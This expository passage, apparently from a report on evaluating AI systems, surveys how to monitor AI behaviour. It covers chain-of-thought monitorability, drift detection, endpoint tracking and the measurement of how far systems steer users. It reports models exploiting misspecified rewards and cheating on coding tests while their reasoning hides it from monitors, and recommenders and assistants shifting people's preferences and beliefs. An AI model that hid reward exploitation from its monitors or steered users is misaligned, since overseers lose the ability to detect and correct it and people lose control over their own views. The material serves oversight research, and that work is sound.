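In all these experiments, the reward matched the instructions in the prompt. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) instead trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One rewarded answers that broke a stated word limit, another rewarded judgements that favoured Gemini's answers over equally good ones from Claude, and the third rewarded programs that passed only some of their tests. For comparison, they trained the same models with the correct rewards.

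The models trained on the wrong rewards learned to earn them, but their reasoning seldom showed that they were doing so. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs where a model exploited the reward. Because it flagged so little, the average intervention score was 0.13, below the 0.25 that random flagging could reach. On the length task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, but their answers could be three times too long. A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09 over a weaker one, since it can't find evidence that isn't in the text.

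Something similar would happen to the news assistant if it were instructed to inform readers but rewarded according to their ratings. It could keep reasoning about how to inform readers while its answers became more flattering. A hint test might miss this problem, because a monitor can pass the test by spotting a mention of the hint, and the assistant's prompt doesn't mention ratings. The problem can also arise when the instructions and rewards don't openly contradict each other. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompts but still rewarded long answers, the average score stayed low, at 0.19 compared with 0.21 with the limit.

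Developers can train for monitorability directly. Yan and Hewitt had an AI model infer what the reward favoured, then trained new models to mention it in their reasoning. The monitor caught 85% of exploits, up from 18%, but also raised more false alarms. Fu and colleagues tried three training methods on three models and scored each result with three monitors. The score rose in all 27 combinations with the upper limit and in 26 of them with the lower one. They didn't test whether the gains carry over to process and outcome-property tests, or to models that try to hide their reasoning.

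Anwar and colleagues, without using a monitor's verdicts, rewarded reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. They started from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests without revealing it in its reasoning. The third version in the table also had a penalty for changing what the model does after a given piece of reasoning. The last column is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate.

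| Version | Cheating caught | Honest programs flagged | Simple g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| With the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the penalty has the highest score, but it could be less useful in practice than the version with it. If 100 of 10,000 programs cheat, the monitor without the penalty would flag about 55 of them along with 1,990 honest ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. With the penalty, it would flag 37 cheating programs and 386 honest ones, and about 9% of its flags would be right. G-mean² weights both error rates equally however rare cheating is, so a developer needs to report the two rates separately.

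Once a developer trains a model for monitorability, a high monitorability score is also weaker evidence that people can follow how the model reaches its decisions. The developer needs some tests that were not used in training, preferably with different monitors and different kinds of behaviour.

### Systems that write no reasoning

Many decision-making systems, such as programs that rank posts or score loan applications, write no reasoning. Language models may also come to need less written reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that such a model may be able to complete tasks about ten times longer than before without reasoning, measured by the time they would take a person.

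An evaluator can still measure whether people can predict what such a system will do. Suppose an editor sees 100 pairs of stories and predicts which story in each pair the news assistant will rank higher. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the editor got 80 right last year and only 62 this year, on equally difficult pairs, the assistant's choices have become harder to predict. The drop is nearly three times the difference that chance alone would typically produce, but the evaluator would need to test several editors to rule out a change in one person's judgement.

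People can predict a system's decisions without understanding how it reaches them. If the assistant puts politics first in 95% of cases, an editor who always predicts politics will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the other 5%. The fair baseline is therefore the success rate of someone who always predicts the most common decision. This baseline rises as a system becomes more homogeneous, so a growing share of correct predictions may only mean that the decisions have become more alike.

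The same approach can test explanations, including the short reasons the assistant prints beside its choices. Yan and Hewitt cite studies that check whether a model's explanation helps predict what the model will do when the input changes. If editors predict no better with the printed reasons than without them, the reasons are little help in understanding how the assistant decides.

Evaluators can also run an intervention test without a monitor by changing one detail at a time and recording how the decision changes. If moving a flood from a large city to a small town lowers its rank, location affects the assistant's ranking, whatever reason the assistant gives. This method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test.

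People can also use a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a system's behaviour from its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision. Anwar and colleagues found that their training helped both probes and text-reading monitors to predict unsafe behaviour. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and it doesn't explain the decision in a way people could follow.

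## Statistical tests for distribution drift

A developer can compare two samples of a system's activity to check whether the system has changed, even without understanding how it reaches its decisions. The *reference window* is a sample from a period the developer treats as normal, and the *current window* is a recent sample. *Distribution drift* is a change in the statistical make-up of the system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them.

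### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

Suppose the reference window for the news assistant is January and the current window is June. The inputs have drifted if readers now ask more about housing and less about sport. The outputs have drifted if more answers focus on cost. The relation between inputs and outputs has drifted if the assistant now answers the same question differently.

*Concept drift* usually means a change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines it this way. For example, if the government postpones a new railway, the correct answer to "When does it open?" changes even though the question and the assistant do not. Logs are enough to detect a change in inputs or outputs, but detecting concept drift requires up-to-date correct answers.

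A change in outputs may reflect only a change in inputs. If users ask more about budgets, more answers will mention cost even if the assistant treats every question as it did before. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) therefore provides separate tests for the inputs, the outputs and the relation between them.

### The population stability index

Banks use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people for whom a scoring model was built. If p is a category's share of the current window and q is its share of the reference window, the index is the sum over all categories of

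(p − q) × ln(p/q).

Suppose half the railway answers in January focused on cost and half on travel time, and in June 60% focused on cost and 40% on travel time. Cost contributes 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.018, and travel time contributes −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022. The index is about 0.041.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a common rule of thumb that a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

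The main problem is that the rule of thumb does not account for sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference window is very large, the index times the number of current items approximately follows a chi-square distribution. For two categories, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore 3.84 divided by the number of current items. With 50 answers the threshold is 0.077, so a 60/40 split could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers it is 0.004, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the same split. Under the rule of thumb, both cases count as no substantial change.

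In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that every alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, the index set off an alarm on all 30 days when the batches held 50 records, on about 12 days when they held 150, and on fewer than 2 when they held 200. These alarms came from random variation, which adds about 9/50, or 0.18, to the index for a single characteristic when there are ten groups and 50 records. Each record had 14 characteristics.

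Like entropy, the index gives little weight to rare cases, so it can't replace a separate count of them. If the village's share of the railway answers falls from 1% to 0.1%, the village adds only 0.02 to the index. If its share falls to zero, the formula gives infinity, so analysts replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.01% makes the village's contribution 0.05, and using 0.0001% makes it 0.09.

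### A two-sample test for text

Free text has no ready-made categories, but a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two items are, makes it possible to compare two collections of text directly. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures whether texts resemble others from their own window more than they resemble texts from the other window. Its square is

average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

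Suppose the developer takes 100 answers from January and 100 from June. The average similarity is 0.70 within January, 0.74 within June and 0.70 between the two months, so the result is 0.70 + 0.74 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.04. To find out whether chance could produce this, the developer mixes the 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the result. The developer does this 999 times. If 12 of the splits give 0.04 or more, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3%, which is evidence of drift.

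The kernel determines what the test can detect. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a kernel based on the number of substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so it responds to wording. A kernel that compares embeddings responds to meaning, but misses differences that the embedding model doesn't capture. *Failing Loudly* (2018) warns that kernel tests lose much of their power when each item consists of very many numbers.

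A test may raise few alarms because it is insensitive. In Singh's simulation, MMD with default settings gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the simulated drift, including a 20-year shift in people's ages. A simpler test that examined one characteristic at a time caught the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, with less than one false alarm a month.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell January's answers from June's. If the two months don't differ, the classifier will be right about half the time on answers it hasn't seen. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) tests whether its accuracy is significantly higher than that. The developer has to train a new classifier for each window.

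### Window length, repeated tests and slow drift

Short windows reveal sudden changes quickly but can miss gradual ones, while long windows are better at detecting gradual changes but slower to reveal sudden ones, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. Windows should also cover whole weeks, because performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its performance. A developer who compares a Monday morning with a Saturday night could mistake such a cycle for drift.

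Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of giving at least one false alarm in 30 days if the results are independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined developers' common practice of repeating a test on the latest data every time a new score arrives. This practice gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

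One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This makes real changes harder to detect and requires knowing the number of tests in advance. Li instead uses an *e-process*, which works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, at each new score, bets that drift has occurred. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every score and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

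A test can miss slow drift if it uses a *moving reference*, comparing each window with the previous one. Suppose the share of cost answers rises by two percentage points a month, from 50% to 74% in a year. PSI is only about 0.002 between one month and the next, but reaches 0.25 by the end of the year against a *fixed reference* from its start. However, a fixed reference goes out of date, and the news assistant's answers should change as the news does. Using both references helps to separate sudden from gradual change. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, compares each run with baselines from two windows, partly to catch gradual decay.

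Even a fixed reference fails if performance is already declining when the reference is taken. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed sessions in which performance fell from the first turn, so the reference data already included the decline. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector caught the later change in only 6.7% of cases, barely more than chance.

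### Tracking deployed language models

Most organisations use language models through an *endpoint*, an online address that their software sends requests to. The provider can change the system behind it without telling them. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Later studies monitor endpoints continuously.

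In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply, and compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public.

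Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. The best evidence of the method's accuracy comes from a controlled test on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. The method scored a randomly chosen comparison with an altered copy higher than a comparison of a model with itself about 92% of the time (chance is 50%). The kernel test from *Model Equality Testing* did so 67% of the time. These figures measure how well a method ranks the comparisons, so the detection and false-alarm rates still depend on the threshold. The moving reference suits abrupt updates but could miss a change spread over months.

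A second method needs only the model's output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can then make one much more likely than the other. They took 50 reference answers per prompt from each of 53 endpoints, then three new answers a day for 23 days. If two words are equally likely, all three answers will be the same 25% of the time, which looks like a change. The researchers therefore averaged over up to five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts, one of which matched a provider's public record of replacing one model with another.

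*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers' embeddings with a fixed baseline. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. In controlled tests, the monitor detected all five kinds of change. It detected four at the next hourly check, including a new model version and a less precise storage format for the weights, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, although it had run only a few checks before each change.

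Real services varied more. In November 2025, one company's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 set off an alarm at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint set off none. A third company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers when the monitor detected a change in December. That alarm was correct, but a broken machine caused it.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose an alarm goes off because the share of railway answers that focus on cost has risen from 50% to 60%. The cause could be any of the four trajectories, a routine update, or a change in who uses the assistant. To narrow this down, the developer can give the live assistant a fixed set of prompts, which shows whether the assistant has changed. The developer can also give this month's questions to a frozen copy from January, which shows whether the questions have changed.

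| Possible cause | Why more answers focus on cost | Fixed prompts, live assistant | New questions, frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenising | Readers reward cost answers, so they become the standard format | Rises | Steady |
| Opaque | The choice of focus now depends on something the printed reasons omit | Rises | Steady |
| Collapsing | Articles on other aspects have dropped out of the training data | Rises | Steady |
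| Steering | The assistant has taught readers to care mainly about cost | Steady, unless the assistant has also changed | Rises |
| Routine update | The new model happens to favour figures | Rises | Steady |
| New readers | A taxpayers' group has started to use the assistant | Steady | Rises |

The checks separate changes in the assistant from changes in the questions, but they do not distinguish between the several possible causes of each. They also do not detect growing opacity if the mix of answers stays the same, as it may.

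The fixed prompts have to go through the interface that people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far xAI's model Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, the scores in October 2025 ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, with no documented version change. The average score through the developer interface was 24.8 both times, so a monitor connected only to that interface would have missed the change on the website.

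A drift test that compares a model with a frozen copy works only while the copy remains available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had four models make investment decisions in September 2025 about start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the test. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. An organisation that needs a frozen copy for longer has to hold the weights itself. The copy's training data also won't cover later events, so it may answer questions about them oddly.

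A *version log* records what changed and when. If the share of cost answers jumps on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. *GardenBench* (2026), a small daily test of language models, recorded a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July 2026, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. Without a dated log from the provider, any link between the two is a guess. Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version that produced it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also start in the retrieval system, the tools or the rules for refusing requests, so the log should cover these too.

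If an AI judge decides which answers focus on cost, an update to the judge can also set off the alarm. Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The news assistant can't affect those scores, so a change in them suggests that the judge has changed. In tests with a real change of judge model, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs.

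If the questions have changed, the developer can check whether readers who were already using the assistant in January are asking different ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found marked differences in prompts between user groups and regions as well as over time, so new readers alone could trigger an alarm. New readers are the more likely explanation if the long-standing readers' questions haven't changed. If those questions have changed, the cause may be the assistant or the news, and the developer can only tell which by comparing these readers with similar ones randomly assigned a different version of the assistant.

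## How far a system moves the people it serves

If the news assistant's long-standing readers ask about politics twice as often in June as in January, the cause may be the assistant or an election. To tell which, the developer needs to know what the same readers would have asked if the stories had been ranked differently, or if they hadn't used the assistant. Nobody can observe that, so every measurement of steering has to estimate it from a comparison.

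### Drift that a system causes itself

The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes drift that comes from outside, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from drift that a deployed model causes. For example, if a model predicts which patients will return to hospital and staff give extra care to those it flags, fewer of them return, and the old relation between symptoms and readmission no longer holds. Researchers call this *performative* drift because the model's predictions help shape the data that later predictions depend on.

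Real drift is usually caused partly by the system and partly by outside events. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents this mixture with a weight that runs from 0, if the system causes all the drift, to 1, if outside events cause all of it. The tests for distribution drift described above respond only to the total, so even a perfect test can't show how much the assistant contributed.

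### Performative power

In 2022, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far an operator could move people. *Performative power* is the largest average change in participants' data that any allowed action of the operator could cause:

P = max over actions f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here N is the number of people, z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is the same person's data if the operator took action f. The function dist measures the distance between the two, and E averages over random variation.

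Suppose the news assistant has three readers, and we measure how many minutes a day each spends on partisan stories. The operator can leave the ranking alone, put partisan stories first or put local stories first.

| Reader | Now | Partisan first | Local first | Change, partisan first | Change, local first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 40 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Cleo | 30 | 30 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
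| Average | 20 | 31.7 | 13 | 11.7 | 7 |

The operator's performative power is 11.7 minutes, the larger of the two averages. If the operator could choose a different ranking for each reader, it could move Ana by 30 minutes, Ben by 10 and Cleo by 6, and its power would rise to 15.3 minutes. Hardt and colleagues show in a theoretical model that personalisation increases power, while competition and outside options reduce it. In that model, two firms whose services are perfect substitutes can have no power.

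The measure depends on which people and data the evaluator chooses. Minutes spent reading, for example, don't measure beliefs. If the participants are newspapers instead of readers, the same formula can measure how far they would rewrite their headlines to suit the assistant. High power doesn't prove steering, because the operator may never take the action that would move people most.

### Estimating influence by experiment

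The operator can assign readers at random to the current ranking or a new one. An election then affects both groups alike, apart from chance differences, so the gap between their averages estimates the effect of the ranking. Performative power is the largest effect that any allowed action could have, so the effect of any one action is a lower limit on it.

The gap between averages can also understate the effect of that one action. Suppose a new ranking adds 15 minutes to Ana's reading time, takes 15 from Cleo's and leaves Ben's unchanged. Their reading times have changed by an average of 10 minutes each, but the group average is still 20. The evaluator would also have to compare the spread, which has narrowed from 10–30 minutes to 15–25.

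Another design compares each person's behaviour under different versions of a system. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) used a Firefox extension that replaced the new tab page. The researchers switched remotely between four versions of the page in five-day blocks and logged which sites each participant visited. They found that recommendations strongly reduced exploratory browsing. Short blocks suit habits that return to normal quickly, but they suit beliefs less well because a belief acquired in one block persists into the next and makes the two blocks look alike.

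To measure attitudes, an evaluator therefore needs separate groups, a longer period and a survey outside the app. Each group needs about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level, and about 6,300 for half that shift. The survey also has to include people who stopped using the assistant. If a partisan ranking drives away moderate readers, for example, the remaining readers will be more partisan on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

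### Estimating influence from records

Regulators and academics usually can't run experiments on a platform, so Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of display position instead. Suppose records show that moving a story from the second slot to the top adds 3 clicks per 100 readers. An operator who swapped the top two stories for everyone could change clicks by at least that much, so a published position effect gives a lower limit on the operator's performative power over clicks.

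For broader effects, the usual method is to find readers with similar histories who received different recommendations. But a platform that always recommends politics to people who read politics provides no such readers. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, found a way round this by following consumption over time. In their model, what a person consumes this week depends on last week's consumption x, last week's recommendations u and an outside shock ξ:

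xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ.

The investigator wants to know the function g, which is the effect of the recommendations. A jump in the price of Bitcoin, for example, can make people watch more videos about cryptocurrency, and the platform responds by recommending more of them. One shock generally isn't enough to estimate g, because interest and recommendations rise together. With shocks in two successive weeks, the earlier one still affects the platform's current recommendations, while the later one independently changes what people watch. The records then include people who have the same current interests but get different recommendations.

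This works only if the platform responds to the shocks and if recent weeks capture everything important about the past. Cheng and colleagues argue that the second condition is reasonable for platforms' recommendations because platforms retrain so often. That condition is harder to defend for readers, whose political views may depend on what they read years ago.

### A detector for self-caused drift

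A developer can test whether a system is causing drift by varying the system's behaviour on a schedule and checking whether the data change with it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that does this. It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and reverses the pattern after a set number of items. If predictions attract more items of the same kind, each kind will become more common only while the pattern favours it. A statistical test compares the data under the original and reversed patterns.

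The news assistant's developer could promote politics for one period and sport for the next, and count the questions about each at the start and end of every period. An election would also prompt questions about politics, but those questions wouldn't follow the promotion schedule.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 items. Longer periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no self-caused drift, the detector still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, although the significance threshold was 1%. The detector also gives users predictions that don't take into account what they want. It missed more of the drift when the researchers gave it only some of the items and gave the rest to an ordinary model.

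### Why predictable people are worth more to a predictor

A system that predicts people can improve its score by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues write the error after release as a sum:

error after release = error on today's people + (error on the people they become − error on today's people).

Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the part in brackets. Suppose a reader chooses politics half the time and sport half the time. The best forecast is 50%, and its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the assistant gets this reader to choose politics 90% of the time, the error of the best forecast falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, even though the assistant has learned nothing about the reader's original tastes. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain this way, so a firm with little power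 does almost as well by learning from existing data.

A system may not learn to steer people even if it would gain from doing so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. They built small tests to find out which training methods lead a learner to act on such incentives.

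In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now, but it stops the other number from varying in the next round, which makes that number trivial to predict. In another test, an action loses half a point now and earns one point in the next round. A learner meant to maximise only its present reward should never take that action.

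Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The measured target stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed, because the copying favoured those that had made their own future easier. Q-learning, a standard method, failed the second test in three of five runs even without such copying.

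The researchers also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased interest in similar ones. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and also changed users' interests faster and further. Some of the drift came from changes in who used the service, as satisfied users returned more often and others left. Drift was greater than under ordinary training only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so a test on a weak early version could miss the extra drift.

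As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence. This reduced failures in the small tests to near the ordinary level, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. The results come from artificial settings that the researchers designed to include the incentive, but they give a developer a reason to repeat tests of influence whenever the training method changes, even if the target doesn't.

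### Preference shifts and "safe shifts"

A developer would rather estimate a recommender's influence before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model infers how preferences change and can then simulate how they would change under a new recommender.

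The researchers define *safe shifts* as changes in preference that they have some reason to trust. A safe shift could be no change from a person's initial preferences, or the change that a recommender picking content at random would cause, which roughly substitutes for having no recommender. They then compare how much people value the new recommender's content after it has changed them with how much they would value it if their preferences had shifted safely. The gap is large if people value the content highly only after the new recommender has changed them.

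Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people, whose true preferences they could look up. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and a second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. A third worked like the second but was also rewarded for content that people would have valued under the safe preferences. The table gives the value of the chosen content, summed over each simulated person's interactions.

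| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest of the three on engagement, the usual measure, with 31% more than the immediate one. But its content had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes people started with. Measuring engagement alone would have hidden this steering.

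With real users, the developer would have to estimate the last two columns. Carroll and colleagues' estimates for the long-term recommender were 1.28 and 2.05 instead of −0.08 and −1.09. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they made this harmful one look mildly beneficial. The simulation also favoured the argument, because the researchers had made people with certain preferences more predictable and therefore more profitable. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

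### Signs of influence in real conversations

The largest body of evidence from an actual assistant comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm:

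- *reality distortion*, in which the assistant confirms or supplies false beliefs;
- *value judgement distortion*, in which the user leaves moral judgements to it;
- *action distortion*, in which the user leaves personal decisions to it, for example by sending messages that it wrote.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. These last two figures are probably too low, since people who come to regret a decision seldom return to the conversation to say so.

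In validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter at such low rates. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, choosing rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't explain all of the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it continued for months, whereas a release alone would have produced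 a sudden step.

Rated conversations may not be representative of all conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about ordinary mistakes and 20 could distort users' beliefs. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, the share that could distort beliefs rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though those 20 conversations are the same. The share could also change because different people are giving ratings or because users have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Repeatedly sampling all conversations at random would avoid the problem caused by fewer complaints, but not the one caused by users' greater willingness to discuss personal troubles.

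Approval also seemed to depend on whether users noticed the influence. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more approval than average, while those with signs that users regretted something they had done got much less. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers didn't change much, so the model did little to encourage or prevent them.

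In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users arrived with a belief, asked the assistant to confirm it and built on the answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these users would have found confirmation elsewhere.

### Whether AI errors pass into human forecasts

Forecasting offers a cleaner test, because events eventually show who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three language models from different companies made strongly correlated errors on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. People who relied on any of them would therefore tend to go wrong in the same direction.

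For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the human community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the models' predictions. But people could have moved the same way just by following the news, because later human forecasts and the models' forecasts both tend to be closer to the truth than old forecasts are. Spiro therefore estimated together how far the forecasts moved toward the true outcome and how far they moved toward the models' forecasts.

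| Pull on the human forecast | Share of the gap closed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 6.1% | 3.3% to 8.9% |
| Models' forecasts | 2.3% | −2.7% to 7.3% |

The models' pull was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests about 500 questions would be enough, but based on the study's standard error, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,300. The later forecasts also came only about two months after the launch, when few forecasters may have been using the models. And people on Metaculus were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

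A second comparison found that human errors across five subject areas followed the models' pattern before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but not afterwards, when the correlation was −0.28. With only five points, the later figure could easily be chance. The earlier one suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. If so, a later resemblance wouldn't show that people had learned from the models.

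### Growing reliance and gradual disempowerment

Influence that is small in one conversation may grow with use. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who can always ignore an AI adviser. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at zero, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the person follows the advice 37% of the time after five messages and 54% after ten. The share levels off at 67%.

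In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by simply answering the person if a session lasts 15 rounds, but it does best by building up the person's reliance if the session lasts 16. A safety test with short sessions would not reveal this problem. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses changes that have already happened. The work is purely theoretical, and it leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own.

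In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put forward the corresponding argument about whole societies, *gradual disempowerment*. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI systems outcompete people in the economy and in making culture, so institutions depend less and less on human participation. People can then no longer keep those institutions in line with human values, even if no AI system seizes power. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people who let AI make their value judgements outcompete those who don't.

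One objection is that delegation can be a free and sensible choice. Sharma and colleagues accept that someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered. Competition may also protect people, since they can leave an assistant that serves them badly, but it protects them less if rival assistants share the same faults or if people don't notice what has changed. The evidence also falls well short of supporting the conclusion. Severe cases are rare among Claude conversations, Spiro found no clear transmission of errors, and neither study measured whether people had lost influence over an institution.

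### Choosing a baseline that allows for learning

Reading the news is supposed to change people's minds, and Krueger and colleagues point out that a system shouldn't try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A baseline therefore has to distinguish steering from ordinary learning and persuasion, and each of the obvious baselines has a weakness.

| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
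| Readers' views at the start | Counts everything they learn as influence |
| Random content | Changes people too: in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, preferences drifted under it |
| No assistant | Unassisted skills fade with disuse, as Oberman notes, so the comparison becomes less realistic over time |
| Another version of the assistant | Misses any influence that both versions share |

When a question has a known answer, the evaluator can account for people's movement toward the truth, as Spiro did. The remaining movement is closer to harmful influence. Questions of value have no known answer, so the most useful comparison for them is between versions of the system that differ only in what the developer optimised.

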